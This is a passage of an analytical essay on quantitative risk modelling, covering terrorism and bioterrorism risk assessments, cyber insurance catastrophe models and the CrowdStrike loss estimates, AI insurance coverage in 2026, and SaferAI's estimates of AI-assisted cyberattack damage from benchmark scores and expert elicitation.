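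RMS considers its US frequency well supported. It counts 30 major plots that led to convictions in the decade after September 2001, or three a year. In roughly the same period, the authorities failed to stop only three major plotters, whose bombs in a shoe, in underwear and in a car in Times Square all failed. RMS's analysts allowed for such near misses by estimating how often the plots would have succeeded with different luck, and found that the result closely matched the model. This is a sensible way to get more information from a short record, but it isn't an independent test, because RMS also sets the frequency using plots that led to convictions.

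Counting only successful attacks leaves their frequency very uncertain. If no major plot succeeded in ten years, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3 successful attacks a year. That is consistent with one every four years or one every 400. RMS argues that the frequency has narrow limits because any successful attack would provoke a strong response from the police and intelligence services. This is a good reason to doubt that there will be ten large attacks in a single year, but it does little to narrow the estimate of the long-run average.

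In 2023, Mitchell and Silke still listed two basic tests as future work: running the three models on a standard portfolio, and comparing the modelled losses with real ones. They suspect that insurers find the models good enough partly because there have been so few large losses since 2001. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues suggested that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) should divide up security funds using population weighted by density as a simple indicator of risk until reliable models of attacks existed.

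### An event tree for bioterrorism

DHS's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment used a detailed model to determine which of 28 biological agents, including anthrax and smallpox, deserved the most attention. The analysts built an event tree, which follows an attack stage by stage and gives a probability to each branch. They used physical models for the consequences, including the spread of aerosols in different weather and the contamination of food and water, but got the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions from intelligence specialists.

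DHS had asked the National Academies to review the method, and the review committee criticised it harshly in 2008. The summary of the committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objects that the tree represented terrorists' decisions as random events, an approach appropriate for natural disasters. A terrorist, however, can observe the country's defences and look for a weakness. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, for example, an attacker may switch to another. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

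The committee also found mathematical errors and an epidemic model with far more detail than the data could support. DHS had reported each agent's risk only relative to the total, so officials could not see the estimated deaths or probabilities. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these problems.

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, later developed the main objection with Louis Anthony Cox. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they imagine that experts rank five attacks by likelihood and that the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. The attacker therefore carries out the third, whatever order the experts chose.

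The government could prevent this by keeping the ranking secret. But Brown and Cox argue that fixed probabilities can still mislead the defender, because the attacker may learn something before acting. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no extra defence. The defender can concentrate on one target, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which reduces them to 200,000 at either. The expected deaths then depend on what the attacker can find out:

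| Defence | The attacker knows only the odds | The attacker can find out whether B will work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who knows only the odds always picks B, so the defender should spend the whole budget on B. But an attacker who can investigate B first will find in 40% of cases that attacking it won't work and will try A instead, so splitting the budget is better. A defender who doesn't know which situation applies can split the budget to keep the worst case as low as possible, and Brown and Cox recommend this cautious approach.

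Experts could still reach the right answer if they knew about the attacker's research, since they could then assign A a 40% probability. The difficulty is that the defender's experts usually don't know what the attacker will know. Brown and Cox accept that expert judgement is not the problem in itself.

### Letting the modelled attacker choose

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three alternatives. One is to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Chance events keep their probabilities, but wherever the terrorist has a choice, the analyst assumes the terrorist takes the option with the highest expected damage.

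Another is a defender-attacker-defender model. The government first chooses a set of defences *d* that it can afford. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*. The government then chooses a response *m*, such as distributing a vaccine, from whatever it has already bought. The analyst solves

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m*: damage(*d*, *a*) − reduction(*d*, *a*, *m*)

to find the defences that leave the attacker with the least harmful best option. The remaining alternative was a game-theoretic model with random consequences. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the part of terrorists, as a way to discover attacks that the modellers had overlooked.

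If terrorists want something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the result is an upper bound on the expected damage from an attack, provided that the list of attacks is complete and the damage estimates are right. The model doesn't estimate how often attacks will happen. The committee regarded the frequency stage of DHS's tree as a distraction and wanted the department to remove it. These models can help a government decide how to spend a defence budget, but on their own they can't produce a yearly risk figure like the one for a chemical plant.

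### The department's reply

DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence specialists had already considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences of an attack when they estimated the probabilities. It also disputed the assumption that terrorists know which choices would do the most damage, because biological attacks involve many steps with unintuitive effects and the US government's own models could not always predict the outcome. A realistic model of terrorists' decisions would need to include what they believe would happen, and DHS had even less data on their beliefs than on their actions.

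DHS also disputed much of the technical criticism. It admitted one mathematical error but said this had not affected the results. It also said that the committee had reviewed an epidemic model intended for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006, and that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking of agents. The parallel analysis offers limited reassurance, since DHS carried out both analyses and may have made the same mistakes in each.

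DHS was right that a perfectly informed attacker is unrealistic, but its own method made the specialists' reasoning hard to check or reuse. Specialists who allow for terrorists' reactions do so with particular defences in mind. If officials want to know how buying a new vaccine would change the risk, the specialists have to estimate the probabilities again, whereas an analyst with a decision model can recalculate them.

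DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. It had already made some changes for 2008 and planned to study decision models the following year. But it still reported relative risks in 2008, with an improved formula, and it kept using event trees. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reports that DHS uses them to analyse nuclear terrorism.

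The 2023 review also discusses adversarial risk analysis, a newer method that Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The analyst models the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. Solving the decision for many possible sets of aims and beliefs gives a probability for each attack. This makes the probabilities an output, as the committee wanted, without assuming that the attacker knows everything. The method works best when there are few possible attackers and the analyst knows their goals and abilities fairly well. The 2023 review describes it as hard to use for opportunistic terrorists, and suggests that officials may often get more from narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation.

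## Cyber insurance models: losses without a physical hazard

Terrorism modellers can calculate what a bomb does to a building, but insurers who cover companies against hacking and computer failures have no comparable physics to use. One attack with malicious software can reach companies on several continents within minutes. Attackers also learn, and their targets keep changing their software. Insurers have nevertheless sold cyber cover since the 1990s, and S&P Global reports that they collected nearly $15 billion in premiums in 2025. This market is probably the closest commercial precedent for pricing the risks of AI.

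Most cyber losses are small and affect a single company. Insurers worry more about accumulation, where many customers claim at once because they share a supplier or a piece of software. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a report for an association of insurance chief executives, examines this problem.

Suppose an insurer covers 600 companies, and each has a 1-in-50 chance per year of an outage that costs the insurer $160,000. (These figures are invented.) If the companies run their own computers and the outages are independent, the insurer pays about 12 claims in a typical year, or $1.92 million. If all 600 rent their computers from the same cloud provider, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $96 million in one day. The yearly average is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

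### From a customer list to a loss

A cyber catastrophe model has much the same stages as a model of hurricanes or terrorism, but it starts from data about companies instead of maps and building plans. The data cover each company's size, industry and structure ("firmographics") and its hardware, software and outside suppliers ("technographics"). With the company's consent, a program on its network can record these details directly. Otherwise, specialist firms scan what is visible from the internet for weaknesses, such as web services that lack the latest security fixes. The modeller uses these data to estimate which companies would fail together.

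The modeller then writes scenarios, such as an outage at a large cloud provider or a ransomware attack. Ransomware locks a victim's data until someone pays. Some vendors group events into families, so a cloud outage counts as one type of event whether an attack or a mistake caused it. For malware that spreads by itself, some modellers borrow equations from epidemiology, in which each company is susceptible, infected or recovered. Pain notes that such models can predict the frequency of attacks better than standard actuarial methods, but are hard to run and fit to data.

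Event frequencies are the weakest input. An actuary can fit a curve to past claims and extend it to rarer events, but the result depends heavily on a record that contains no true catastrophe. For example, someone who extrapolated from recorded cloud failures would probably conclude that an extreme outage was impossible (RMS, 2019). The specialist vendors therefore rely mainly on experts to judge how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.

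Most of the cost comes from business interruption, the income a company loses while its systems are down. In a 2019 study of a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio, which Insurance Journal reported, business interruption made up 92% of the insured cost of a long cloud outage.

The insurer's loss is simple to calculate once the modeller has a duration. Suppose each company in the example above loses $10,000 an hour and its policy starts paying after eight hours. A 24-hour outage then costs the insurer 16 × $10,000 = $160,000 per company. A 12-hour outage costs $40,000, so halving the outage cuts the loss by three-quarters. If engineers fix the problem within eight hours, the insurer pays nothing. Duration matters here roughly as much as distance does in a gas model, but no equation predicts how long engineers will take.

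CyberCube, one of the main vendors, and the reinsurer Munich Re asked 93 cybersecurity experts for some of these missing numbers. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* summarises the answers. Most thought that a severe malware attack could infect a quarter of the world's systems and fully compromise 15%. They expected large cloud outages to last hours or days, but thought they were unlikely to exceed 72 hours. Effective precautions, such as prompt security fixes and data backups, could make a company 50% to 80% less likely to be affected by widespread malware.

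The experts also estimated that a company would lose about 1% of its yearly revenue if its most important cloud provider went down for a day. A day's revenue is 0.27% of a year's, so by this estimate a one-day outage costs more than three and a half days of sales. That could be right if companies also pay for repairs and lose later orders, but cybersecurity experts may not be the best people to estimate those losses. Munich Re says that the survey fills gaps where data are limited or absent. The two companies use the survey's results in their models, so comparing the models with the survey is not an independent test.

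### Three models, one portfolio

In the first public comparison of cyber models, at a London conference in 2019, modelling companies estimated losses for the same 46 American companies. RMS, which took part, reports that after excluding one clear outlier, the highest estimate of the 1-in-100-year loss was 4.1 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of the 1-in-10,000-year loss was 6.7 times the lowest. Some of the disagreement came from inputs that had little to do with hacking, such as one company's yearly revenue, which was estimated at anywhere from $750 million to $75 billion. Teams in the ASSURANCE exercise had similarly disagreed about the length of a pipe.

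Pain reports a later comparison, in which Guy Carpenter ran three vendors' models on an artificial portfolio representing the whole market:

| Worldwide insured loss | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's RMS | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-in-50-year | $24 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion | 4 |
| 1-in-200-year | $33 billion | $26 billion | $16 billion | 2 |

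The twofold range here is much narrower than the factors of thousands in ASSURANCE, but it compares total losses, whereas ASSURANCE compared frequencies of single accidents. The frequencies behind the total losses differ more. On RMS's figures, insurers should expect a loss of $16 billion or more once in 200 years, while on CyberCube's they should expect a loss 1.5 times as large once in 50 years.

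The vendors' figures for extreme losses have moved closer together over the years, partly because vendors adjust their models to match the views of insurers. Simon Heather of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re describes this practice in a section he contributed to Pain's report. One vendor's documentation describes feedback from a panel of market experts, and another vendor attributed changes in its largest modelled losses to market sentiment. The vendors' agreement is even less informative than agreement between analysts who follow the Dutch coloured books, because the vendors are partly copying their customers' opinions.

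The models can also change a lot without any catastrophe to learn from. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) tested new versions of the three models on the same 50,000 insured companies. Cyence's estimates of extreme losses had fallen considerably because its modellers had removed some of the most severe events as implausible. CyberCube's had risen significantly because its modellers now thought the largest events would affect more companies. The effect of a company's revenue was still the biggest source of disagreement. The vendors also disagreed more about small companies, for which they often had to make assumptions in place of missing data. The sample included technographic data for fewer than 10% of the companies.

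Insurers can't settle these disagreements by looking at past catastrophes. The nearest candidate is NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in economic losses. Insurers paid about $3 billion of that, mostly under ordinary property and liability policies. Pain concludes that nobody can validate the models for extreme events. Vendors can argue that a past attack would have been far worse with different luck or aims, as RMS did for failed terrorist plots, but they have no good way to estimate the probability of the worse version.

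### CrowdStrike as a test

A smaller event in July 2024 let the vendors test at least part of the calculation. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but the disruption lasted longer, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) describes how the broker estimated the insured loss within two weeks.

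Some vendors' catalogues contained only deliberate attacks, and no scenario matched an accident like the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter's analysts picked the most similar events and adjusted them for the affected versions of Windows and CrowdStrike's market share. They also left out costs that follow an attack but not an accident, such as ransoms and forensic work. They estimated losses of $300 million to $1 billion.

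Other companies used different methods and counted different losses. CyberCube estimated insured losses under standalone cyber policies. The insurer Coalition considered only American policyholders (Day, 2024, *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under*). Parametrix, another modelling company, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and assumed that insurers would pay 10% to 20% of them (Society of Actuaries, *CrowdStrike Disruption*). The head of Beazley, a leading cyber insurer, gave the highest forecast of insured losses (Insurance Insider, *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*).

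| Forecaster | Estimated loss | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition | At most $960 million, possibly under $300 million | Insured, US policyholders |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured, Fortune 500 |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured, standalone cyber policies |
| Beazley's chief executive | Low single-digit billions | Insured |
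| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic, insured or not |

Most of the estimates of insured losses overlap, which makes the forecasters look more consistent than they were. Cyence's estimate of losses across the whole economy was well below Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone, so the two disagreed about the damage itself, before accounting for how much of it insurers would cover.

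Claims were lower than most had forecast. Araullo reports in *Cyber reinsurance market expands amid new capacity and competition* that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re found insurers' losses fell below the early range of $400 million to $1.5 billion because few claims came in. A year after the outage, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible. If the total was under $400 million, the low ends of Coalition's and Guy Carpenter's ranges could still be right, but Beazley's forecast was more than double the actual figure.

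Waiting periods probably explain much of the gap. Cyber policies typically start to pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had their computers running again by then. As in the invented example, a modest error in the estimated length of the outage produces a large error in the estimated claims.

This test was easy in one respect, because the forecasters already knew what had happened and only had to estimate the loss. It also provides little evidence of how well the models handle the rare catastrophes they are built for. CyberCube classed the outage as a loss that its model produces every two to six years, even though it might have been the largest in the history of dedicated cyber insurance.

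Guy Carpenter counts five such mid-sized events between May 2023 and July 2024 and calls them "Kitty Cats", meaning small catastrophes. It finds them harder to model than the largest disasters, and the vendors' results differ more for them. But they are the only accumulation events frequent enough to check a model against.

### Why a capped loss is not a known risk

Insurers can sell cover without placing much trust in the models, because every policy has a limit and waiting periods screen out short outages. Pain reports that more than three-quarters of 11 insurers and reinsurers polled used fixed scenarios, or scenarios with return periods set by expert judgement, to decide how much cyber risk to accept. As in terrorism insurance, such a scenario can be useful without any probability. In one extreme scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, an attack on a financial payment system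 costs the world economy $3.5 trillion.

Insurers also pass much of the risk to reinsurers. A quota-share reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and claims, while an excess-of-loss reinsurer pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. After the CrowdStrike outage, some quota-share reinsurers received claims, but excess-of-loss reinsurers mostly avoided them because their contracts limited cover for accidents.

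Catastrophe bonds pass a small part of the risk to investors, who earn interest on the money they put up but lose it if a specified disaster happens. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports only one new cyber bond by July 2026, a $35 million issue called Cumulus Re for the reinsurer Hannover Re. It pays out when a major cloud outage meets conditions set in advance, without waiting for claims to be added up. Cyber bonds made up 1.3% of outstanding catastrophe bonds and similar investments. S&P attributes this mainly to plentiful ordinary reinsurance, but says uncertainty about extreme losses also keeps investors cautious.

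Investors in Cumulus Re know they can't lose more than $35 million, but they still need the probability of a loss to decide how much interest to ask for. If the chance of a total loss is 1% a year, they should expect to lose an average of $350,000 a year, compared with $1.4 million if the chance is 4%.

For the market as a whole, the cap on insured losses is much too high to replace an estimate of them. Pain cites an analysis that puts the combined limits of all cyber policies at roughly $360 billion to $500 billion, at least ten times the 1-in-200-year losses in the vendors' models and more than 25 times premiums at the time. Insurers could not hold that much capital against so small a market, so they must judge how much of the total they might have to pay.

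A policy limit also does not reduce the damage. Insurers paid less than a third of the cost of NotPetya, and by Parametrix's figures, the affected companies bore at least 80% of the CrowdStrike losses. An insurer can reasonably ignore losses above its limits when it assesses whether it will stay solvent, but a regulator estimating how much harm an AI model might do to the public has to count them.

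### AI cover in 2026

Insurers learned from NotPetya that a policy could cover computer attacks without mentioning them, a problem they call "silent cyber". Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. Insurers now face the same problem with AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines their response by comparing 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions, and classifying each pair as covered, unclear, excluded or not addressed. The researchers relied largely on insurers' public statements, including marketing, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

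Insurers have gone in opposite directions. RAND studied filings with US state regulators, lawsuits and incident databases for a September 2026 report. The insurance journalist Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes three groups:

| Position | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Exclude AI | Verisk's standard wording, available since January 2026, removes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from liability policies. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that even covers false claims about a company's AI. |
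| Cover AI | Munich Re insures against poor performance, bias and false statements by AI models. AXA XL covers poisoned training data, and Coalition covers some deepfake fraud. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell dedicated AI policies. |
| Say nothing | Most insurers, whose policies neither include nor exclude AI. |

Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but the AI exclusions are optional, and RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. The number of customers who have lost cover is therefore unknown. Customers whose policies don't mention AI may be covered, but they are more likely to end up in a dispute.

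Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. The cover is mainly for model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as real-world data diverges from its training data. This is one of the easier AI risks to insure because the insurer and the customer can agree on a measure of accuracy and test it regularly, without having to predict what a criminal will do with the model.

In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it does not reach the top 20 in claims data. The insurer Allianz explains that claims handlers file most AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability. Allianz calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg, which may be true, but insurers can't estimate total AI losses from these records.

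The losses that appear in lawsuits also differ from those in news reports. RAND found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the training of models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer that priced liability cover from the incidents alone would therefore give little weight to the most common type of lawsuit.

### Many claims from one model

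Leung and colleagues regard many supposedly new AI perils as familiar ones, such as fraud by an executive who lies about a product's AI. The only problem they consider new for insurers is that many companies depend on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind other AI products. An error in one of these models could produce claims from all the companies that depend on it at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many companies.

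The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example of this kind of event, since one company's update reached all the affected customers almost simultaneously. Everyone noticed within minutes, and a waiting period could exclude the shorter interruptions. But a foundation model that starts giving subtly wrong advice might stay in use for months before anyone noticed. The insurer would then have to decide when the event began, whether a thousand bad decisions count as one event or a thousand, and which of them people would have made anyway.

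RAND describes other ways for AI losses to accumulate. Attackers could exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, or use AI to strengthen existing kinds of attack. A court could also rule that a common practice had been illegal all along, making many companies liable at once. Hazard models drawn from engineering would not include such a ruling.

CyberCube has begun to map these losses but has not published a loss curve for them. Its September 2026 framework is a grid of six families of AI events and eleven types of policy, as Hinton reports in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (2026). CyberCube leaves every square blank and asks each insurer to mark whether its own policies would pay. This is a sensible first step, since an insurer can't add up its exposure until it knows what it has promised to cover. But the grid is closer to a plant assessment's list of scenarios than to its estimates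 of frequency and consequence.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in how large the danger looks. The estimate comes without a yearly probability, so an insurer could use it as a stress scenario but not to set a price.

Scholars and analysts disagree about how much of this problem is temporary. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 Geneva Association finding that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated. They note that many existing policies already cover AI liability without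 naming it, and they predict that dedicated cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about the market, but a thriving market in AI cover would not mean that anyone had measured the risk of an AI catastrophe. Cyber insurance grew more than tenfold in a decade while its catastrophe models remained untested.

### Adding AI hackers to a cyber model

Insurers have so far treated AI mainly as a multiplier of existing cyber risks. In April 2026, CyberCube suggested that this approach might no longer be enough, because AI was increasing the speed, scale and coordination of attacks, according to Insurance Times (2026).

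The figures from the three-vendor comparison can illustrate the effect of such a multiplier. Suppose AI makes every attack four times as frequent but no more severe. The old 1-in-200-year loss then becomes the new 1-in-50-year loss. The 1-in-50-year figure would rise from $6 billion to $16 billion in RMS's model and from $10 billion to $26 billion in Cyence's, but only from $24 billion to $33 billion in CyberCube's. The same assumption about AI would therefore raise an insurer's estimate by more than 150% or by less than 40%, depending on which model it used.

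A multiplier on frequency also leaves out any change in how far an attack spreads. If AI helps attackers find similar flaws in many products at once, companies that seemed independent could suffer losses together. The modeller would then have to revise the assumptions about which companies share weaknesses, and past claims would be a poor guide for doing so.

Insurance prices cannot replace these calculations. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that cyber insurance prices were still falling in October 2026, despite warnings from the head of JPMorgan about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. S&P Global Ratings attributes the long fall in prices to intense competition and plenty of capital, even as attacks increase. It also says that better defences, some of them using AI, have limited losses. Prices could therefore fall while the underlying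 risk rises, so an insurer that wants to account for AI hacking still needs a separate estimate of how much AI models help attackers.

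## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Developers can measure how well an AI model hacks, but an insurer or regulator needs to know how much more damage criminals will do with it. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published the fullest public attempt to estimate that damage from measurements of hacking ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates how the yearly damage from each would change as AI models got better at two hacking tests. The project carries out the scheme that Touzet and colleagues, also from SaferAI, had outlined.

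Each of the nine models multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose (these figures are invented) that 100 criminal groups each try 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million

Now suppose AI raises every factor by half. The damage becomes

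150 × 15 × 0.075 × $300,000 ≈ $51 million

The total is five times as high, even though no single factor has doubled. Errors multiply the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each factor by 50% also gets a total five times the true value.

### Choosing the attacks

SaferAI's researchers describe an attack by who carries it out, against whom and how. In a companion paper on the method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They cut these to nine:

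| Scenario | Attacker | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing to redirect an invoice payment | Lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium firms |
| Flooding a website with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, telecoms, retailers |
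| Ransomware, small target | About ten professionals with $1 million | Firms with 75 to 250 staff |
| Ransomware, large target | About ten professionals with $1 million | Firms with up to a few thousand staff |
| Sabotage, small target | Leading state-level hacking unit | Regional electricity company |
| Sabotage, large target | Leading state-level hacking unit | Electricity company in several states |
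| Espionage | Top-priority unit of a major state | Missile and aircraft maker |

The researchers favoured attacks that have been common, that are realistic for the attacker and that differ from one another, and they kept only those in which they expected AI to help. This makes sense if the aim is to find dangerous cases, but readers can't infer much about cyberattacks in general from a finding of uplift in most of the nine. They also can't add the nine together to get the world's total cyber risk, the way a plant analyst adds up leaks and ruptures. The researchers narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate, and they say that covering much more of the total would take many more models.

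### The steps of an attack

The chance of success is the most detailed factor. Murray and colleagues split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics". They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, and they assume that the attacker has to pass every step. For ransomware against a small firm, these are the main steps and the approximate chances of passing them without AI:

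| Step | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% |

Each chance applies only to attackers who have passed the previous step. Multiplying the first five gives 11%, and including the sixth gives the share of attempts that end with a payment, about 3%. If AI made each of the six steps a tenth more likely to succeed (60% becoming 66%, for example), the overall chance would rise by 77%.

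When an attacker can try several methods of passing a step, the model treats them as independent and calculates the probability that at least one succeeds. If two methods each work 40% of the time, that probability is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%.

The scheme treats every step as either a success or a failure. A real intruder might copy half the files, or get in but leave traces that make a later step harder. The researchers accept this simplification because a more detailed model would need many more estimates.

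### A baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues took their baseline from police and government reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before widespread criminal use of AI. A specialist then reviewed each model.

The data are poor because criminals publish only their successes, victims often keep quiet, and nobody outside the gangs knows how many attacks they attempt. Even the size of a ransom is hard to estimate. For LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, the researchers' notes give an average of $53,000 per American attack between 2020 and early 2023, about $30,000 per payout in 2024, and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the group. These figures may not measure the same thing, but the choice of year could change the damage estimate several times over, even before accounting for AI.

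The researchers tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and showing it to one specialist, who objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude in the methodology paper that the process works as planned. The result is encouraging, but the test was small. A reviewer who can spot planted errors may still share the modellers' own mistakes, and the researchers worry that a finished model will bias a reviewer's opinions towards it.

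### From test scores to attackers

The researchers then looked through more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks for a measure of AI ability that they could connect to each factor, and chose two. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a record of how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark was close to being solved when the study began, and the researchers could rank the tasks in both by difficulty.

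The researchers asked experts to estimate each factor's value, assuming that attackers have full use of an AI model and that a given task is the hardest one the model can solve more than nine times in ten. They repeated the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone with a new model can then find the hardest task it solves that reliably and look up the estimated risk, without gathering the experts again.

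The lookup assumes that a model which can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, but real models don't behave like that. OpenAI's o3 had the best BountyBench result the researchers knew of. It had found five of the flaws, numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on the researchers' ranking from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks from number 1 whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks of the first 14 tasks add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved two of those 14 and three harder ones.

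They also made a mistake in applying the rule. For the scenario that human experts estimated, they represented o3's ability with a task they describe as number 13, but their table lists it as number 16, which is above the cutoff. If the table is right, the rule would have selected task number 3, and the experts' estimate for current AI should have been based on a much weaker model.

### Nine experts and two rounds

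The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario, which has ten factors that needed estimates. Each factor had five tasks, which made 50 questions, and every expert had to answer them all twice.

The procedure, known as the IDEA protocol, is a modified form of the Delphi method that AIR used for terrorism:

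1. Each expert works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. The experts meet to discuss their reasons. In this study the meeting took place online, and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) led it.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The analysts combine the second set.

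Asking experts to choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The discussion lets them correct misunderstandings, and the private second round makes it easier to disagree with the group.

The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts were also uncertain about how crime works. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware gangs, because they thought the main obstacle was gaining acceptance from other criminals. LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code. AI could also allow more attacks by doing much of the slow technical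 work, but a gang that attacks more often attracts more police attention.

Some of the answers suggest that the experts' task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers probably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts took much more account of disagreement than others. This check doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. (Experts' record on AI forecasts is a separate question, for which the evidence on biological risk is better.)

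### AI models in place of experts

SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to imitate experts. They wrote five characters for it to play, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and asked each the same kind of question. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

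On the ransomware scenario, for which the researchers had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

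Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one model played all five, so their opinions were hardly independent. The researchers dropped the discussion rounds because they didn't noticeably improve the simulated experts' estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, even though the question assumed that a model able to solve that task could also solve the easier ones. The researchers suggest that Claude's sense of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking.

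The test covered only one scenario and found large disagreement on four of its ten factors, so it is weak support for relying on simulated experts in the other eight scenarios. It does suggest that the totals for those eight are more likely to be too low than too high, compared with what human experts would have estimated.

### Combining the estimates

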